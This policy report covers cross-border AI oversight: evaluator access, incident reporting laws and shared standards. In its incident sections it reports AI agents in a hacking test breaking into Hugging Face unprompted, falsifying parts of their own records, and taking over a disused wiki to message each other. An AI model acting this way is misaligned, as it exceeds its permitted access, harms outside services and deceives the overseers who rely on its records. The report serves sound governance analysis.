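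Anthropic has already started the arrangement voluntarily. It announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The November redactions show how limited this freedom to publish can be when the company still controls the evidence.

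*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected more broadly to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow the AI race while his own company was winning it.

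Legislation could answer part of this criticism by giving evaluators a right of access that the company cannot withdraw and letting a public body appoint and pay them. A bank supervisor has that kind of authority, while METR currently depends on Anthropic's permission. A law would not solve the staff shortage, though. Six people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they would still depend on the company's search tools.

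Cotra doubts that auditors have enough to audit yet, because companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. She wants the evidence to be public so that more people can help develop the methods. The redactions at Anthropic show why companies may resist. As one compromise, an evaluator could show the full evidence to several governments' institutes, which would have to keep it confidential.

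### Privacy, secrecy, cost and open weights

Monitoring public use means processing what people type, which can include medical problems, business plans and other people's names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to use only the data its purpose requires and to delete that data when it is no longer needed. These rules do not forbid misuse monitoring, but they make it hard to keep every conversation in case it proves useful later. Some business customers also have contracts that bar the provider from storing their prompts.

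If Anthropic had deleted all its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident in August. Keeping those logs raised few privacy problems because they recorded the company's own tests. A developer could therefore keep full records of training, tests and internal agents for a long time, and delete ordinary customer conversations quickly unless its filters flag them. Internal records still need some protection because they can reveal what individual employees did.

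Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A record of rising test scores can reveal that a new training method works, and computing records can reveal a model that the company has not announced. A joint programme would need to decide which foreign officials could see such records, especially if their country has a competing developer.

The burden of monitoring grows with use, because filters need computing power for each conversation they check, and controls that block an agent until someone approves its action slow the work. Large companies can absorb this more easily than small ones. Governments could help by sharing tested filters and limiting the most demanding checks to models near a dangerous threshold.

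Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on private computers, where the developer cannot see requests or stop an agent. Companies that host the model can monitor their own customers, but this covers only part of its use. In Paris, developers still wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety.

The capabilities of an open-weight model are easier to monitor because any government institute can download the model, retest it with new tools and test the most popular modified versions. A year after release, an institute might find that a model has become more dangerous, but nobody could recall the copies.

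### Signals that governments could share

The Paris signatories saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", meaning signs that something may be about to go wrong. They did not list the signals, but governments could exchange several useful ones without sharing users' conversations or names.

| Signal | Invented example | What another government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases by category | 140 attempts to build malware in 300 million conversations | Whether one kind of misuse is growing at several companies |
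| Threshold crossings | A model passed its developer's threshold for cyberattacks on 3 March | When to run its own tests or warn hospitals and power companies |
| Monitoring coverage | The monitor covered 97% of internal agents and was out of service for six hours | How far to trust a low number of cases |
| Action taken | The developer removed one tool for two days | Whether triggers lead to a response |

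Governments should share confirmed cases, because the number of automatic alarms depends heavily on the filter. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of which involve serious misuse. A filter that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else raises about 100,900 alarms, of which only 900 are real. A filter that catches the same misuse but wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else raises about 10,900. A government that compared only the alarms would think that a service using the first filter had about nine times as much misuse as an identical service using the second.

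Counts can still identify people if they are too detailed. A report of one biological weapons case in a small country in a particular week might point to a single laboratory. Authorities could combine weeks or countries until each count is large enough to avoid identifying anyone. They could send urgent individual cases to the police through existing legal channels.

A notice that a model has crossed a threshold reveals little about how the company trained it, so it should be easier to share than the underlying test results. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a crossing at one company may indicate much less danger than a crossing at another. The notice would need to include the test, the threshold and whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the result.

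## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Governments can exchange counts of misuse once a month, but a single serious incident may require a warning within hours. After someone notices that a model has caused harm, its developer decides whether the event meets a legal definition of a serious incident. An authority receives a short first notice, then a fuller account once the developer has investigated. Officials decide which other governments to tell and which companies to warn. Later, developers and regulators may change their tests or rules to prevent similar incidents.

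An incident report can stop at any of these points. Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after an incident and sharing information across borders.

### The OECD's common form

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a form that governments could share. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including a public database of AI harms and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

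| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; OECD principles involved |
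| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system was in use |
| Data | None | Link to the training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | None | What the system was doing; how autonomously it could act |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information |

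A valid report can therefore omit the date, the country, the AI system and its developer. Anyone can use the form, and a person harmed by a chatbot's advice may not know which company's model produced it. But seven mandatory fields are too few for a warning between governments. An official who learns only that "an AI agent" caused "economic harm" cannot tell which companies to contact, or whether a second report describes the same event. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields mandatory, and any authority that handles frontier models would need to do so.

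The form covers both incidents and hazards. In an incident, an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Whoever files the report chooses one of five severity levels, from hazard to disaster.

No country has to use the form. In draft guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align its incident reporting with the OECD's "wherever possible". The OECD planned to test the form by letting the public submit reports to its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects news stories. But the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) still analysed press coverage, sorted into 14 themes. Journalists rarely hear about an incident inside an AI company until someone chooses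 to make it public, so the monitor is weakest for frontier models.

### What the laws count as reportable

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, and New York will start in January. The Chinese rules in the table are cybersecurity measures that apply whether or not AI is involved.

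| Rule | What counts | Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models | The model's provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | The same, with cybersecurity breaches as a separate category | Providers that signed the safety and security chapter | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
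| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | The system's provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California SB 53 | Four types of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
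| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four types | Frontier developers | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures (since November 2025) | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | Network operators in mainland China | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

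The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act does not clearly define many of these terms. A company could reasonably wonder whether a few days of repair work at another firm count as "serious harm to property".

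California's definition is narrower. A developer must report an event only if it fits one of these descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
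- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights but has not yet used them, a developer that signed the EU code must tell the AI Office within five days. California's law requires no report until somebody gets hurt, by which time the warning is much less useful.

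Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but the postponed rules determine which systems are high-risk, so the article will have little to apply to until they take effect.

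A first notice can be incomplete under both EU schemes. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's signatories first report seven items, including the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report analysing its causes within 60 days after that. The Commission's template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. This omission matters little within one office, but a foreign authority that receives only one of the reports could mistake early guesses for final findings.

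### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had not told them to attack anyone. OpenAI reported that the agents also broke into one other outside service. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited and mentions no injuries.

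The victim, Hugging Face, knew about the attack before the agent's developer, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

The deadlines below count from 20 July. If an authority decided that OpenAI had known enough on 19 July, each date would be a day earlier.

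| Rule | Did it require a report? | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably, if the Act covers the models involved | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market | None |
| California SB 53 | Arguably not | 4 August, if it applied |
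| New York RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force | 23 July, if it had been in force and had applied |
| China's measures | Not for OpenAI; only a mainland network operator that suffered a serious enough breach would have to report | None |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The difficulty is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI chiefly blamed a research model that it had never released. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from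 a test.

Under California's law, only the description involving deception could apply, because nobody died or was injured. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts did not settle it. They also thought it would be hard to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. On 26 August METR published evidence on deception, finding that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. California's deadline would have passed 22 days earlier. This timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that the law makes developers establish what an incident means before they must report it, although the purpose of a report is to help people find that out.

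None of these rules required OpenAI or an authority to tell other governments about the incident, although developers all over the world download models from Hugging Face. Those governments learned of it from the companies' public statements.

### Investigating the incident

METR's investigation at OpenAI produced far more information than a report under California's law would have. The law requires a developer to give the date of the incident, a short plain statement of what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

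OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. The scope covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or a later compromise of its internal systems. METR therefore did not examine why OpenAI took until 19 July to notice, which a regulator would most want to check.

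The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for similar events. The AI Office now has the legal power to obtain some of this, but the unit that enforces the rules had 36 people when its powers began, according to TNW. The unit could examine one incident of this size thoroughly but would struggle with several at once.

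### Near misses and incidents without damage

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so an industry that studies them can learn before anyone gets hurt. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots since 1976 and removed the pilots' names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots can confide in NASA more easily because it has no power to punish them.

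AI laws mostly leave out near misses. The EU code mentions them only in connection with the final report on a serious incident, where a developer must describe any related patterns it has found. A developer whose agent tries and fails to break into a hospital's computer systems has no deadline for reporting it.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how unclear it is which incidents must be reported. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and spent two months posting about 18,000 messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it was filed, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. In the other case,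 known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also noted that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

OpenAI thus reported one incident with no proven damage but did not report another. A foreign government that counted its reports would learn more about how OpenAI interprets the law than about how its agents behave.

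Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety or security failures. A wider definition produces many more reports. They suggest regular summaries for most events and rapid notice only for the most severe, and would let companies combine and anonymise cases. Governments could share these summaries widely because the summaries contain few secrets. But a summary can obscure an unusual event that deserves attention, so authorities would need the right to request the details behind an entry.

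### Protection for those who report

A company that reports an incident gives its regulator evidence against itself. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it can fine a provider that supplies incomplete information. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, states more explicitly that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. A similar provision in AI law would give developers less reason to keep quiet, while still letting regulators punish the failure that caused the incident.

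Voluntary openness also needs some protection. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced its decisions while drafting and editing its report, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with a right of access would not have to consider whether its wording might affect future invitations.

Employees may know about an incident that their employer has decided not to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (Uuk, 2025) reports that the Commission opened a channel in November 2025 through which they can tell the AI Office directly. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also lists whom they may tell, including the state's attorney general and federal authorities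 but not foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who reported an incident to the AI Office could therefore not count on SB 53 for protection, even if the victims were European.

In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers safe channels for reporting. To make that promise useful across borders, each government could treat a report to any signatory's authority as it would treat a report to its own.

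### Secrecy and the danger of helping attackers

Parts of an ongoing investigation have to stay secret. The police may want to preserve evidence, the victim's systems may still be vulnerable, and early explanations are often wrong. A detailed report can also teach others how to repeat the attack. For example, the OECD's form has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, which can help an engineer repair a fault but are dangerous to publish in a public database.

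Security researchers usually handle this problem by telling the maker of the faulty software first, agreeing on a publication date and withholding the technical details until users can install a fix. Many response teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender marks how widely a message may be shared. A red message is only for the people who receive it. They may share an amber message within their organisation and perhaps with its clients, a green one with the wider security community, and a clear one with anyone.

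The same markings could distinguish separate versions of an AI incident report. The public version might name the affected service, the dates and the steps users should take to protect themselves. Security teams at other developers would receive enough detail to search their own logs, and only the victim, the investigators and a few government specialists would see how the attack worked. Developers can give a useful warning before they have a full explanation. OpenAI, for example, contacted Hugging Face about protective steps before it had confirmed that its own agents were responsible.

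Legal limits can delay the sharing of even the versions that carry little risk. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena write that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality agreement. Governments would need to sign those agreements before an incident, because lawyers cannot negotiate one in the 24 hours when a warning is most useful.

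### What cybersecurity alert networks already do

Under NIS2, a company that provides an important service must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and say whether other countries may be affected. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The national response team should reply within 24 hours if it can, and gives advice on request. When an incident concerns several member states, the authorities inform the other states concerned and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Every three months, each country sends ENISA an anonymised summary that includes near misses.

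These networks rely mainly on the victim to report, while AI laws rely on the developer. The Hugging Face case required information from both, because Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI had the records that could identify the agent. If a response team had sent the technical signs of the attack to every frontier developer that day and asked each one to search its logs, OpenAI might have found the cause up to three days before it noticed anything unusual. The break-in was already over by then, but the company could have contained the agents sooner.

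A cyber alert works because the recipient can act on it, for example by blocking an address or installing a patch. Such alerts suit an attack by an AI agent on someone else's computers, but they suit other AI incidents less well. If a developer discovers that its model hides mistakes from its supervisors, there may be no address to block, and only the developer can change the model. Other developers could still check whether their own models do the same if the alert describes the behaviour precisely enough to test.

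The Paris signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and wanted to build them on existing cybersecurity arrangements, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also saw value in sharing information on "AI control incidents", which could include events like the wiki takeover that no cybersecurity rule clearly covers. Companies could share this information directly with each other, as could governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all signed, so an alert could have reached both sides of the July incident even though the US government did not join.

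The signatories did not decide who would run the alerts, which events would trigger one or how quickly a recipient must respond. Without those decisions, the declaration adds a purpose and a list of willing participants to networks that already exist. The participants could start without a new institution by naming a contact who answers at any hour, agreeing on a short form that requires the date, system and developer, and adopting the traffic-light markings. They could then test the network with an invented incident and measure how long a victim's warning takes to reach a developer in another country.

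## Methods for making standards work across borders

A developer that sells one frontier model in ten countries may have to prove much the same things to ten regulators. Governments can reduce this repetition by adopting a single standard, publishing tables that match one framework to another, accepting each other's tests and audits, or asking for evidence in the same format. They can combine these methods, but none removes all the extra work.

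### Adopting a single standard

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known candidate for a worldwide AI standard, in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, not for how a model behaves. A company obtains a certificate in five steps:

1. It decides which of its products and departments the certificate will cover.
2. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.
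3. It follows its new procedures for long enough to produce records, audits itself and has senior managers review the results.
4. An outside certification company checks the documents, interviews staff and inspects the records.
5. The auditors return each year for a smaller check and repeat the full audit after three years.

The main costs are staff time and audit fees, which are harder for a small company to bear. In return, a company can show the same certificate in Tokyo and Toronto. But the auditors only confirm that the company has a procedure for testing its models and follows it. They do not judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but the certificate did not prevent the eleven-month classifier gap it disclosed in August 2026.

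European harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard for particular requirements of the AI Act. Their committees draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission finds that the text fits the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities in all 27 member states must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not.

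The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on data quality would not protect a company if a regulator questioned its cybersecurity. The presumption also has no legal force outside the EU, although another government could cite the same standard in its own law.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption that a company complies with the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act, because the Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 also covers an organisation's own objectives. A company could therefore need two audits of the same departments. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

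A detailed standard can also become outdated. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, examines the EU's 2007 INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to publish environmental data in common formats. By 2023, more than 95% of the required datasets were available, and shared river data helped Germany, France and the Netherlands model floods.

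But Spain spent €48 million converting its land records to the required format and then found that the format worked poorly with modern cloud systems. Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic and EU use, which doubled their maintenance costs. The specifications suited data that rarely changed, so the Netherlands had to build extra software for its live air-quality sensors. Frontier models change much faster than maps, so governments that choose a single AI standard should specify as few technical details as they can.

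### Matching frameworks with crosswalks

A crosswalk matches the requirements of two frameworks without changing either one. Two teams break the frameworks into separate requirements, look for the closest equivalent of each in the other framework, and mark the match as full, partial or missing. Each authority then checks how the other has interpreted its text. They must repeat the work whenever either framework changes.

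In January 2023 NIST published a crosswalk, a table matching corresponding parts, between its AI Risk Management Framework and four other documents: the OECD's recommendation on AI, the proposed EU AI Act and two American policy documents. That October, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority completed one between that framework and AI Verify, Singapore's set of process checks and technical tests. A company that has documented its work for one framework can use the table to find the corresponding part of the other, but neither authority has to accept evidence prepared for the other's framework.

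NIST's first crosswalk also shows how quickly these tables become outdated. The EU adopted the AI Act more than a year later, with duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal. The table covers little of the part of the Act that most affects frontier developers.

Two requirements can share a heading and still impose different duties. The table compares the requirements under three headings in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53.

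| Shared heading | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Difference that the heading hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Signatories report the theft of a model's weights within five days | Developers report a theft only if it leads to death or injury | A company could comply in California and miss the European deadline |
| Outside evaluation | Signatories use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Large developers state how far outside evaluators were involved | "Not at all" is a lawful answer in California |
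| Regular updates | Signatories update reports on their most capable models at least every six months | Large developers summarise the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The two documents cover different activities |

A crosswalk can also pair a legal duty with a voluntary practice. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) matched monitoring after release, which the AI Act requires for some systems, with the "Manage" function of NIST's framework, which is voluntary. A more useful crosswalk would add columns for who must act, by when, with what evidence and under what penalty. It would cost more, because lawyers as well as engineers would have to check every row.

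If every pair of jurisdictions needs its own table to map one set of rules to the other, ten jurisdictions need 45 tables (10 × 9 / 2). If each jurisdiction instead maps its rules to a shared reference, such as ISO/IEC 42001, they need only ten. When one of the ten changes its law, officials would have to revise nine tables under the pairwise method and one under the shared reference. An eleventh jurisdiction would add ten tables under the pairwise method and one under the shared reference.

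Using a shared reference saves work but reduces accuracy, because a company has to translate its evidence twice. If each table matches 90% of the duties correctly, a direct table between Japan and Canada would be right for 90 duties out of 100. Two translations through a shared reference would be right for about 81 (0.9 × 0.9), if the errors in the two tables are unrelated. The company would then have to sort out about 19 duties by hand instead of 10.

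A duty with no equivalent in the shared reference is left out. Governments could therefore use the reference for most requirements and write direct tables for the few where a mistake would be serious, such as incident deadlines.

### Recognising each other's tests and audits

A crosswalk helps a company find the right evidence, while mutual recognition obliges an authority to accept it. Governments would have to set up such a system in roughly this order:

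1. They agree on what evaluators should test, by what method and how precisely.
2. Each country has an accreditation body check that its laboratories and auditors are competent.
3. The accreditation bodies inspect one another, so that approval in one country means much the same as approval in another.
4. Each government gives its regulator the legal power to accept foreign results.
5. An accredited evaluator tests the model once, and the developer sends the results to every member.
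6. Regulators recheck a sample of the results and stop accepting work from evaluators that perform badly.

International networks already organise the third step for other industries. Faveri and colleagues name two, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certification companies. They want both to cover AI, with one certificate for a company's management and another for its product. In their five-year plan for governments, common definitions and measurements come in the first 18 months, and recognition agreements start only after two years. This order makes sense because an accredited laboratory cannot measure a dangerous ability well if nobody knows how to measure it.

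Governments have to pay for the inspections and give up some control. If one member approves a careless evaluator, developers can take their models to that evaluator and then sell them in every other member country. The sixth step is the main protection against this, so a government that joins still needs some capacity to test models itself or a trusted partner that can.

The UK and Canada are still at the first step. In October the Cabinet Office announced joint work on interoperable standards, but neither country has promised to accept the other's results.

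### What happened with Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has the longest record of cross-border recognition in a field close to AI. A laboratory tests a product against written security requirements, and a national scheme certifies it based on the results. According to Common Criteria, every signatory to the recognition arrangement then recognises that certificate.

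*Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF), lists 28 signatories to the Common Criteria arrangement, including the US, the UK, India and Japan but not China. Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Under an earlier text of the arrangement, a country could join without being able to evaluate products itself. A similar rule for AI would let countries without a testing institute benefit from the work of those that have one.

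Evaluations have seven levels, and the laboratory examines the product more thoroughly at higher levels. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* limits general recognition among members to levels 1 and 2. If a manufacturer earns a level 5 certificate in one country, other members need only treat it as level 2.

According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, members recognised certificates up to level 4 under the arrangement of May 2000, which a new one with a lower limit replaced on 8 September 2014. The most thorough evaluations depend more on the evaluators' judgement, so their results are harder for another country to accept. The same problem would affect tests of frontier models, where a government most needs a thorough evaluation.

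Shared instructions can restore some of the lost recognition. Members accept certificates up to level 4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group writes for one type of product. The group for network devices includes companies, government agencies, test laboratories and academics. It also writes a document that evaluators must follow, and members recognise the resulting certificates, according to ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP*. The group issued version 4.0 on 25 November 2025. AI institutes could likewise start with one profile for testing hacking abilities, instead of trying to recognise every kind of safety test at once.

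Members also keep some checks for themselves. The standard does not cover the strength of encryption algorithms, so countries assess those separately. For its national security systems, the US accepts only products tested against profiles it has approved.

The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* reports critics' complaints that nobody controls how manufacturers make a product after certification and that no permanent staff monitor compliance. A certificate also applies only to a particular version, so after a security update a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Frontier developers update their products so often that this would be a constant problem for AI.

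The international arrangement recently had to adapt to a change in EU law. An EU scheme has replaced the national ones, according to FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products. Private companies have issued the new certificates in the EU since 27 February 2026, but the arrangement requires governments to carry out or supervise certification. Its management committee therefore had to create procedures that let private certifiers use the arrangement's mark.

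A separate agreement between France and Germany covers faster, time-limited security tests. It excludes purely commercial certifiers because recognition requires trust "between governmental organisations", according to the text published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Many evaluators of frontier models are private, including METR and the auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord. Foreign governments may refuse to rely on these evaluators unless a public body supervises their work.

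### What happened with medical devices

Medical regulators found it easier to share inspections of companies than decisions about products. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US founded the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017 after a three-year pilot. An approved auditing organisation visits a manufacturer and checks its quality management against the international standard ISO 13485 and the extra rules of each member country where the manufacturer sells. The regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations and can read their audit reports.

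Each regulator decides how to use an audit report. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of routine inspections but still carries out its own when it suspects a problem and before approving some high-risk devices. The EU has taken part only as an observer. Every member decides for itself whether a device may go on sale.

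The programme's main weakness is that an audit of a company's procedures may not reveal a badly designed device, since even a well-run factory can make one. The audit can also cost a small company more than it saves. When Canada made it compulsory, small manufacturers objected to the expense, because those that sold in only one member country had no duplicate inspections to avoid.

The medical programme suggests that frontier AI regulators could fairly soon share audits of a developer's security, monitoring and incident procedures. One team could check these procedures against ISO/IEC 42001 and each country's extra rules. Each regulator would still decide for itself whether a particular model is safe enough.

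### Putting evidence in a common format

A common format for AI evidence is politically the easiest method, because each regulator can keep its own limits and make its own decisions. It would remove the kind of copying that clerks did at many European borders in the mid-19th century, when they had to copy telegraph messages by hand because neighbouring countries used different equipment and codes. Delegates from 20 countries agreed on common telegraph rules in Paris in 1865.

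The simplest existing format is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7. A company answers questions under seven themes, including how it evaluates risks and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation takes little more than staff time. But the answers are largely free text, so two companies can both write that they test for hacking abilities without giving comparable figures. A regulator can use the answers to find out what evidence exists, but not to decide whether a model is safe.

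A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. Many safety cases claimed that a system was no worse than another without establishing how safe the other was. Many did not state how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

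Lee and colleagues designed reusable templates to fill these gaps. The invented example below applies their approach to a frontier model.

| Part of the template | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its filters on and no human help, version 4.1 rarely succeeds in breaking into a simulated company network |
| Threshold | Fewer than 2% of attempts succeed |
| Evidence | Outside testers made 500 attempts in June 2026, and three succeeded; full logs are available |
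| Argument | The network resembles real ones, and the testers used the best attack methods they knew |
| Update trigger | Any change to the weights, filters or tools, or the discovery of a better attack method |

The observed success rate is 0.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, so the evidence supports the claim that it is below 2%. A regulator with a limit of 1% could reuse the logs and most of the argument, but would need more attempts before accepting the model. With the template, both regulators can see that they agree on the facts and disagree only about the limit.

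Lee and colleagues also distinguish claims about the model itself from claims that rely on outside controls, such as filters. The claim in the example relies on filters, so a government would learn almost nothing from it about a stolen copy of the model.

Lee and colleagues propose managing safety cases with a tool that helps developers write them, another that helps authorities check them, and a registry that stores the approved versions. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is much simpler to assess than a frontier model. A template also cannot fix a weak argument, so each regulator would need staff who can question whether a simulated network resembles a real hospital's network.

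Wasi and colleagues propose machine-readable labels, which put the evidence about an AI system in a file that software can read. In their example, the file for a system that ranks job applicants identifies the model by its hash and lists its intended use, data sources, test results, energy use and monitoring arrangements. It also contains hashes of the audit reports and a digital signature. One entry gives the difference between men's and women's results as 0.04, against a limit of 0.05. Another country's software could read the same file, apply a limit of 0.03 and flag the system for review.

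The signature would reveal later changes to the figures, but it would not prove that the original figures were right. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose an easy test, and they want auditors to repeat evaluations on the same data. They would also require companies to explain their choice of measures, allow spot checks on the live model and withdraw a certificate if later monitoring contradicted it.

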